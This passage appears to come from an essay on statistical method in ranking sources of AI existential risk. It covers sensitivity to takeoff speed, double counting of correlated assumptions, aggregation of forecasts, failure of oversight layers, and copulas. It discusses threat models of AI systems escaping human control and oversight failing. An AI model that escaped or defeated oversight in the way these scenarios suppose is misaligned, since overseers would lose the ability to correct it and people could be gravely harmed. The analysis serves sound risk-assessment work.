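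Whether the claim of robustness holds depends on which conclusion it is meant to support. Putera and colleagues' recommendation to Open Philanthropy requires only that catastrophes in which people keep control of AI make up a substantial part of the existential risk. These catastrophes still make up 41% of it when 95% of loss-of-control catastrophes are unrecoverable. Putera and colleagues also give a contrived example in which loss of control makes up 80% of the existential risk, and write that this would justify focusing on it. For loss of control to reach 80% in their tree with the published recovery rates, it would have to make up 69% of all catastrophes, almost twice their estimate. If 95% of loss-of-control catastrophes were unrecoverable, it would still have to make up 60%.

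The recommendation is therefore robust to these changes, at least if one accepts the tree's structure. The order of the two sources is not.

### Takeoff speed in the 2023 tree

Putera and colleagues tested the takeoff weights by lowering the probability of fast takeoff under mild competition from 30% to 10%. But they generally assign a larger share to loss of control when takeoff is fast, so this change moves the result away from the break-even point. The other risk sources combined already outweighed loss of control, and they should outweigh it by more when fast takeoff is less likely.

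Raising the 30% to 50% is a more informative test than lowering it. This moves 8 of every 100 catastrophes from slow to fast takeoff, and would put loss of control first in the ranking if its share under mild competition were about 13 percentage points higher in fast takeoffs than in slow ones.

The published totals don't show how much loss of control's share differs between fast takeoffs and other takeoffs, but they do show how the break-even weight for fast takeoff depends on that difference. Fast takeoff has a weight of 42% in the full tree. If loss of control's share is 10 points higher in fast takeoffs, the two sources are equal when that weight reaches 52%. If it is 20 points higher, they are equal at 47%. Both calculations keep the recovery rates fixed. Putera and colleagues expect fast takeoffs to be harder to recover from, which would lower both break-even weights.

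Differences in alignment give a rough lower estimate of how much larger loss of control's share of catastrophes is in fast takeoffs than in slow ones. Suppose that loss of control makes up 50% of catastrophes with misaligned AI and 8.5% of those with aligned AI, whatever the takeoff speed. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the tree's 35% total for loss of control. Since AI is misaligned in 72% of fast-takeoff catastrophes and 58% of slow ones, the share would be almost 6 points higher in fast takeoffs. Any direct effect of speed, such as less time to switch off a dangerous system, would add to this.

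### Confusing the two kinds of weight

The 42% is a probability of fast takeoff given a catastrophe, although Putera and colleagues based much of it on a forecast that assumes no catastrophe. The table shows how much the difference matters. The middle column gives the forecast that the 42% implies if it is read as a probability given a catastrophe. The last column gives the weight fast takeoff should have in the tree if the 42% is instead the forecast.

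| Danger of fast takeoff relative to slow | Forecast implied by a 42% weight | Weight implied by a 42% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 42% | 42% |
| 1.5 times | 33% | 52% |
| 2 times | 27% | 59% |
| 5 times | 13% | 78% |

Given a catastrophe, the tree's odds of fast to slow takeoff are 42 to 58. If catastrophe is twice as likely under fast takeoff, the odds before conditioning on catastrophe are 21 to 58, so someone who accepts the tree should put the probability of fast takeoff at about 27%. That is hard to reconcile with the tree's starting point, Davidson's view that the step from AGI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year.

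The last row uses the factor of two between the Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates of catastrophe risk under rapid and slow AI progress. That factor may not apply to takeoff speed, but it is not an extreme assumption.

If the 42% is actually a forecast, the correct weight at a factor of two is 59%. The extra 17 points would rank loss of control first if its share is at least about 6 points higher in fast takeoffs than in slow ones. Alignment alone accounts for nearly that much difference in the calculation above, so confusing the two kinds of weight could by itself explain why everything else ranks ahead of loss of control.

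Newer forecasts have a similar effect. Lifland's December 2025 forecast, converted to start at AGI, gives fast takeoff a probability of about 53%. Entering that number directly into the tree would raise the weight by 11 points, but at a factor of two the correct weight is 69%, an increase of 27 points. If loss of control's share is 10 to 20 points higher in fast takeoffs, it would then rank first, accounting for 52% to 55% of existential risk.

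## How correlated assumptions distort the shares

Testing one or two inputs at a time assumes that the rest are right. But inputs tend to be wrong together, because several often depend on the same belief. Someone who thinks powerful AI will be hard to control is likely to assign high probabilities to misalignment, to losing control and to never recovering. If the belief is mistaken, all three probabilities are too high.

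When assumptions are correlated, a person making a single estimate can count the same intuition several times, and a person combining several people's estimates can lose track of who believed what. The second problem matters if the people who expect a fast takeoff are also the ones who expect it to go badly.

A shared belief distorts the risk shares when it affects one source more than the others. For example, beliefs about how hard AI is to control mainly affect misalignment. If a belief scales every source by the same factor, the factor cancels out and the shares don't change.

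### One belief behind several inputs

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* raises three successive figures for fast takeoff: the probability of misaligned AI, the share of loss of control and the chance that a catastrophe is unrecoverable. Each effect could be real, since a fast takeoff leaves people less time to prevent problems, notice them and respond. Someone who believes in all three effects should raise all three figures.

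But each later figure is conditional on the earlier ones. The last figure, which concerns recovery, should be higher for a fast takeoff only if, among catastrophes in which people have already lost control, those with a fast takeoff are harder to undo. They might not be, since an AI system that has escaped control and killed a tenth of humanity could be equally hard to defeat whether it took a month or five years to become that capable. An author who raises the last figure only because fast takeoff seems dangerous in general has already counted that danger in the first two.

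The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. The example is simplified so that people lose control only of misaligned AI. Each increase for fast takeoff is 30%.

| Case | Misaligned AI | Control lost, if misaligned | Unrecoverable, if control lost | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Fast takeoff, one real effect | 65% | 40% | 50% | 13% |
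| Fast takeoff, three real effects | 65% | 52% | 65% | 22% |

If unrecoverable catastrophes from other causes made up 18% of all catastrophes in a fast takeoff, loss of control would rank first if three effects were real and second if one was.

The opposite mistake is also common. People who estimate a long chain of steps may not fully account for the earlier steps having already happened, so their later figures are too low. This is one form of the multiple-stage fallacy. Six steps at 60% each give about 5%. If the first step is 60% but its happening should raise each of the others to 80%, the answer is about 20%. Good Judgment added a question about this fallacy when it asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, about Carlsmith's six premises, according to *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021).

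Shared intuitions also make the 2023 tree less precise than its many branches suggest. Suppose each of its sixteen figures for loss of control has a typical error of 10 percentage points. Independent errors would mostly cancel, so the overall 35% would have a typical error of about 3 points. If the errors all came from one mistaken belief about how controllable AI is, the overall error would be the full 10 points. With the recovery rates fixed, loss of control would then account for 37% to 59% of the existential risk, compared with 45% to 52% if the errors were independent.

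The tree gives only single numbers, which cannot show this. Putera and colleagues list the lack of ranges as one thing that could change their main conclusion.

### Averaging the inputs before multiplying

The second problem can arise even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Take two invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Fast takeoff | Misalignment catastrophe, if takeoff is fast | Both |
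|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Second | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Average | 45% | 35% | 24.5% |

The forecasters' final answers average 24.5%. But averaging each input first and then multiplying gives 45% × 35%, or 15.75%. The difference of 8.75 percentage points is the covariance between the two inputs across the forecasters.

Multiplying by 35% is wrong because that figure gives the forecasters equal weight on what happens in a fast takeoff. Most of the group's probability of a fast takeoff comes from the first forecaster, so that forecaster's view of the scenario should count for more. Weighting their views by 80 to 10 gives 54.4%, and 45% × 54.4% is the correct 24.5%.

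The mistake can change the ranking. If both forecasters put the risk of a misuse catastrophe at 20%, and misalignment were dangerous only in fast takeoffs, misalignment would rank above misuse at 24.5% but below it at 15.75%.

Averaging the inputs can also make the risk look too high. Suppose the forecaster who gives fast takeoff an 80% chance thinks it would have a 10% chance of ending in a misalignment catastrophe, while the one who gives it a 10% chance thinks catastrophe would be 60% likely. Their overall risk estimates are 8% and 6%, which average 7%. The averages of the inputs are still 45% and 35%, so a reader who sees only those averages cannot tell whether the group's forecast is 7%, 24.5% or something in between.

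Multiplying the averages can be reasonable. If the first person were an expert on takeoff and the second an expert on alignment, it would make sense to take one input from each. Averaging the final answers is better when each person's figures come from a single view of how AI works, because that view is likely to be right or wrong as a whole.

### Evidence that views come in clusters

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two views of AI. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Experts who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they tend to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

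A scenario tree would treat whether AI has dangerous goals and whether people can switch it off as separate inputs. Field's results suggest that people who give a high answer to one will often give a high answer to the other.

The answers also differ between professions. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93 on whether people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Safety researchers were more inclined to think that existing methods can produce AGI (3.57 compared with 2.40). A panel with more safety researchers would therefore probably give different values for several inputs at once.

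The survey is better evidence that the links exist than of how strong they are. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and about ten of them were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme. Field's diagram of the clusters includes correlations as low as 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Field also asked respondents how much they agreed with statements instead of asking them for probabilities, and did not ask about takeoff speed.

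The reviews of Carlsmith's report are consistent with clustering too. If two people differed by a factor of ten on each of the six premises, always in the same direction, their final estimates would differ by a factor of a million, which is about the gap between the most extreme reviewers. But an extreme answer on one premise could produce the same gap.

Sources can also be dependent because they draw on the same people. Carlsmith's reviewers include Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Someone who took the weight on fast takeoff from that project and the risk of misalignment from Carlsmith's reviewers would partly be relying on the same people twice, so agreement between the two sources would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

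### Simulations of expert disagreement

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) tried to account for the disagreement with a simulation. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, asking them for the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises, assuming that AGI is invented. The simulation picked a respondent's answer at random separately for each step, multiplied the six probabilities, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

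Bates's headline figure for catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%, and about half of the simulated results were below 3%. One very low answer makes the product tiny, and a high answer to another step cannot offset it because no probability exceeds 100%.

The main objection was that the simulation treats a person's answers as unrelated to each other. A commenter imagined two people, Aida and Bjorn, who give 10% and 99% respectively to every step. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million for Aida and about 94% for Bjorn, which average 47%. If the simulation mixed their answers, only 1 run in 32 would use the same person throughout, and the average result would be 2.6%. The commenter thought real researchers differ in this way, with some more optimistic than others at every step.

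Bates replied that the correlations in his survey were stronger than chance would produce, but mostly involved the step about whether alignment is hard. Another commenter suggested a direct test by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the simulation. The table shows what Bates found.

| Method | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each respondent's answers together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
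| Draw each answer separately | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Separate draws reduced the plain average by almost half. Some respondents had skipped questions, so the two methods would not have matched exactly even without correlations, but the gap is large and in the direction that clustering would produce. An error of this size is too large for ranking risk sources, although Bates thought it tolerable when the estimates themselves differ by factors of ten or more. A source with a 12% risk, for example, would rank below misalignment on one method and above it on the other.

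Most of the fall to 1.6% came from a different choice, reporting the geometric mean of odds. This method multiplies all n people's odds together and takes the nth root, so very low estimates pull the result down sharply. Odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 10,000 give 1 to 100, or about 1%, whereas the plain average of the two probabilities is 25%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean for combining opinions on a single question.

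The geometric mean of odds works badly for risk shares because the parts no longer add up to the whole. Suppose two people both give misuse a 1% risk, but one gives misalignment 1% and the other gives it 49%. The geometric mean of odds is 9% for misalignment and 1% for misuse, but 12.5% for the two together. Plain averages do add up, at 25%, 1% and 26%.

The MTAIR project's 2023 model represents disagreement by fitting a probability distribution to the reviewers' answers for each of Carlsmith's six premises, then sampling from the six distributions. When the modellers started from Carlsmith's own figures and widened the spread, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed. They consider the apparent fall in risk an illusion, since a decision based on expected outcomes depends on the mean. If the argument instead listed six problems and survival required solving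 all of them, more uncertainty would raise the median risk.

The distribution is useful for showing how far experts disagree. But the model draws from each curve independently, which assumes the answers are uncorrelated, and the modellers say this is probably false. If people who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about the others, the mean risk should rise as disagreement grows. Users can avoid the problem by running the model separately on each reviewer's complete set of answers and averaging the results.

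### Safety measures that fail together

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive. They describe four layers of safety:

1. **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it so.
3. **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
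4. **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable systems that do have destructive goals.

Any one working layer prevents destruction, so destruction requires all four to fail. The philosophers multiply the probability that the first layer fails by the probability that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of these probabilities is 50%, the risk of destruction is 6.25%.

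The method uses conditional probabilities, so it is correct even if the layers tend to fail together. However, the probabilities are hard to choose. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the four layers as structurally independent, but later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. For example, if AI systems and humans are in strategic conflict, the systems are less likely to have friendly goals and are harder to control.

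Suppose alignment and oversight each fail half the time overall, but oversight fails 80% of the time when alignment has failed. An author who thinks about each layer separately can easily use the overall 50% for oversight and get a 6.25% risk of destruction. The correct figure would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%.

The paper's examples also show what happens when someone's optimism or pessimism extends to every layer. A strong optimist gives each layer a 90% chance of working, which makes the risk of destruction 0.01%. A pessimist gives each layer a 10% chance, which makes the risk about 66%. The average of these two risks is 33%. But averaging the inputs gives each layer a 50% chance, which makes the risk 6.25%, the same as for the paper's "moderate optimist". A group split evenly between strong optimists and pessimists would therefore look moderately optimistic if it published only its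 average inputs.

Correlation increases the total risk when several safeguards must all fail, but reduces it when a single failure is enough. If humanity faced a 1% risk of destruction in each of 20 centuries, and the risks were independent, the total would be about 18%. If the same hidden fact determined the outcome in every century, the total would be 1%. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about oversight, where small risks build up over time unless they are perfectly correlated. An author therefore needs to know how the risks combine before deciding which way to correct for dependence.

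### Bayesian networks and copulas

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes two tools that can represent these links. It criticises methods that add up the failure probabilities of separate components, because AI risks often come from interactions between systems, users and their surroundings.

Like MTAIR's map, a Bayesian network joins events with arrows. Each event has a table of conditional probabilities. An arrow from takeoff speed to misalignment means the table for misalignment has separate figures for fast and slow takeoff. When evidence changes the probability of one event, the network updates the others.

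A network can help with double counting because its author has to decide which arrows to draw. If takeoff speed affects recovery only by making people more likely to lose control, no arrow runs from speed to recovery. If speed also affects recovery directly, the author adds that arrow and has to explain it.

Leaving out arrows also reduces the number of figures to estimate. The 2023 tree needs 32 figures for irrecoverability, two for each of its sixteen branches. A network in which recovery depended only on takeoff speed and whether people had lost control would need four. But every missing arrow is an assumption, and Touzet and colleagues warn that the structure of a network can be hard to validate. The probability tables also grow quickly. An event that depends on three others needs 8 probabilities if each of those has two possible values, and 125 if each has five.

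A copula describes how quantities vary together, separately from how likely each value is on its own. In the two-forecaster example, the probability of fast takeoff is either 80% or 10%, and the risk within it is either 60% or 10%. The copula is the rule for pairing them:

| Pairing rule | Average risk |
|---|---|
| High always goes with high | 24.5% |
| No link | 15.75% |
| High always goes with low | 7% |

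A realistic copula would have a pairing between these extremes and would allow a range of values for each quantity. Unlike a network, it does not specify what causes the link, so it is suitable for representing forecasters whose opinions are correlated for unknown reasons.

Both tools need information that is scarce. Nobody can estimate the link between fast takeoff and loss of control from past cases, because there are none. Expert answers can replace data, but small surveys measure correlations poorly. With 42 respondents, as in Bates's survey, two unrelated questions could easily show a correlation of 0.25 by chance. Six inputs also require estimates of 15 pairwise correlations. A copula fitted to such answers would describe how experts' opinions vary together, which may differ from how the events vary together.

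The type of copula is also hard to choose. Two types can give similar results for ordinary cases but different estimates of how often several things go badly wrong at once, which matters most for catastrophes. Until better data exist, calculating the shares with several plausible copulas seems more honest than fitting one precisely.

### Whether explicit trees help anyway

A defender of scenario trees could reply that unexplained forecasts have the same problems, only less visibly. Someone who says that misalignment makes up half of the risk, but gives no reasoning, may also have counted one intuition three times, and nobody could tell. Touzet and colleagues make a similar case for Bayesian networks, whose assumptions others can inspect.

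Correlated assumptions are a good reason to publish trees rather than only a single number. Putera and colleagues give separate probabilities of misalignment for fast and slow takeoffs, so readers can question the difference, or remove it and recalculate.

But a tree shows only the links between variables that it includes. The 2023 tree has no branch for how competent governments are, although someone who thinks they are incompetent might expect more intense competition, weaker oversight and slower recovery. That belief could affect figures throughout the tree without appearing in it. An estimator could make the belief explicit by filling in the tree twice, once for competent governments and once for incompetent ones, and weighting the two results. This doubles the number of inputs, so it is practical for only one or two of the most influential beliefs.

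The remedy is simpler for groups of forecasters. If a survey publishes each person's complete set of answers, readers can multiply each person's answers before averaging, without a copula. They can't do this with only the average or median for each question.

Keeping the answers together doesn't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Touzet and colleagues recommend diverse panels so that individual biases average out, but a bias that most of the panel shares will remain in the average, however many people take part. Comparing results across groups, such as safety researchers and other academics, would at least show how much the ranking depends on who is asked.
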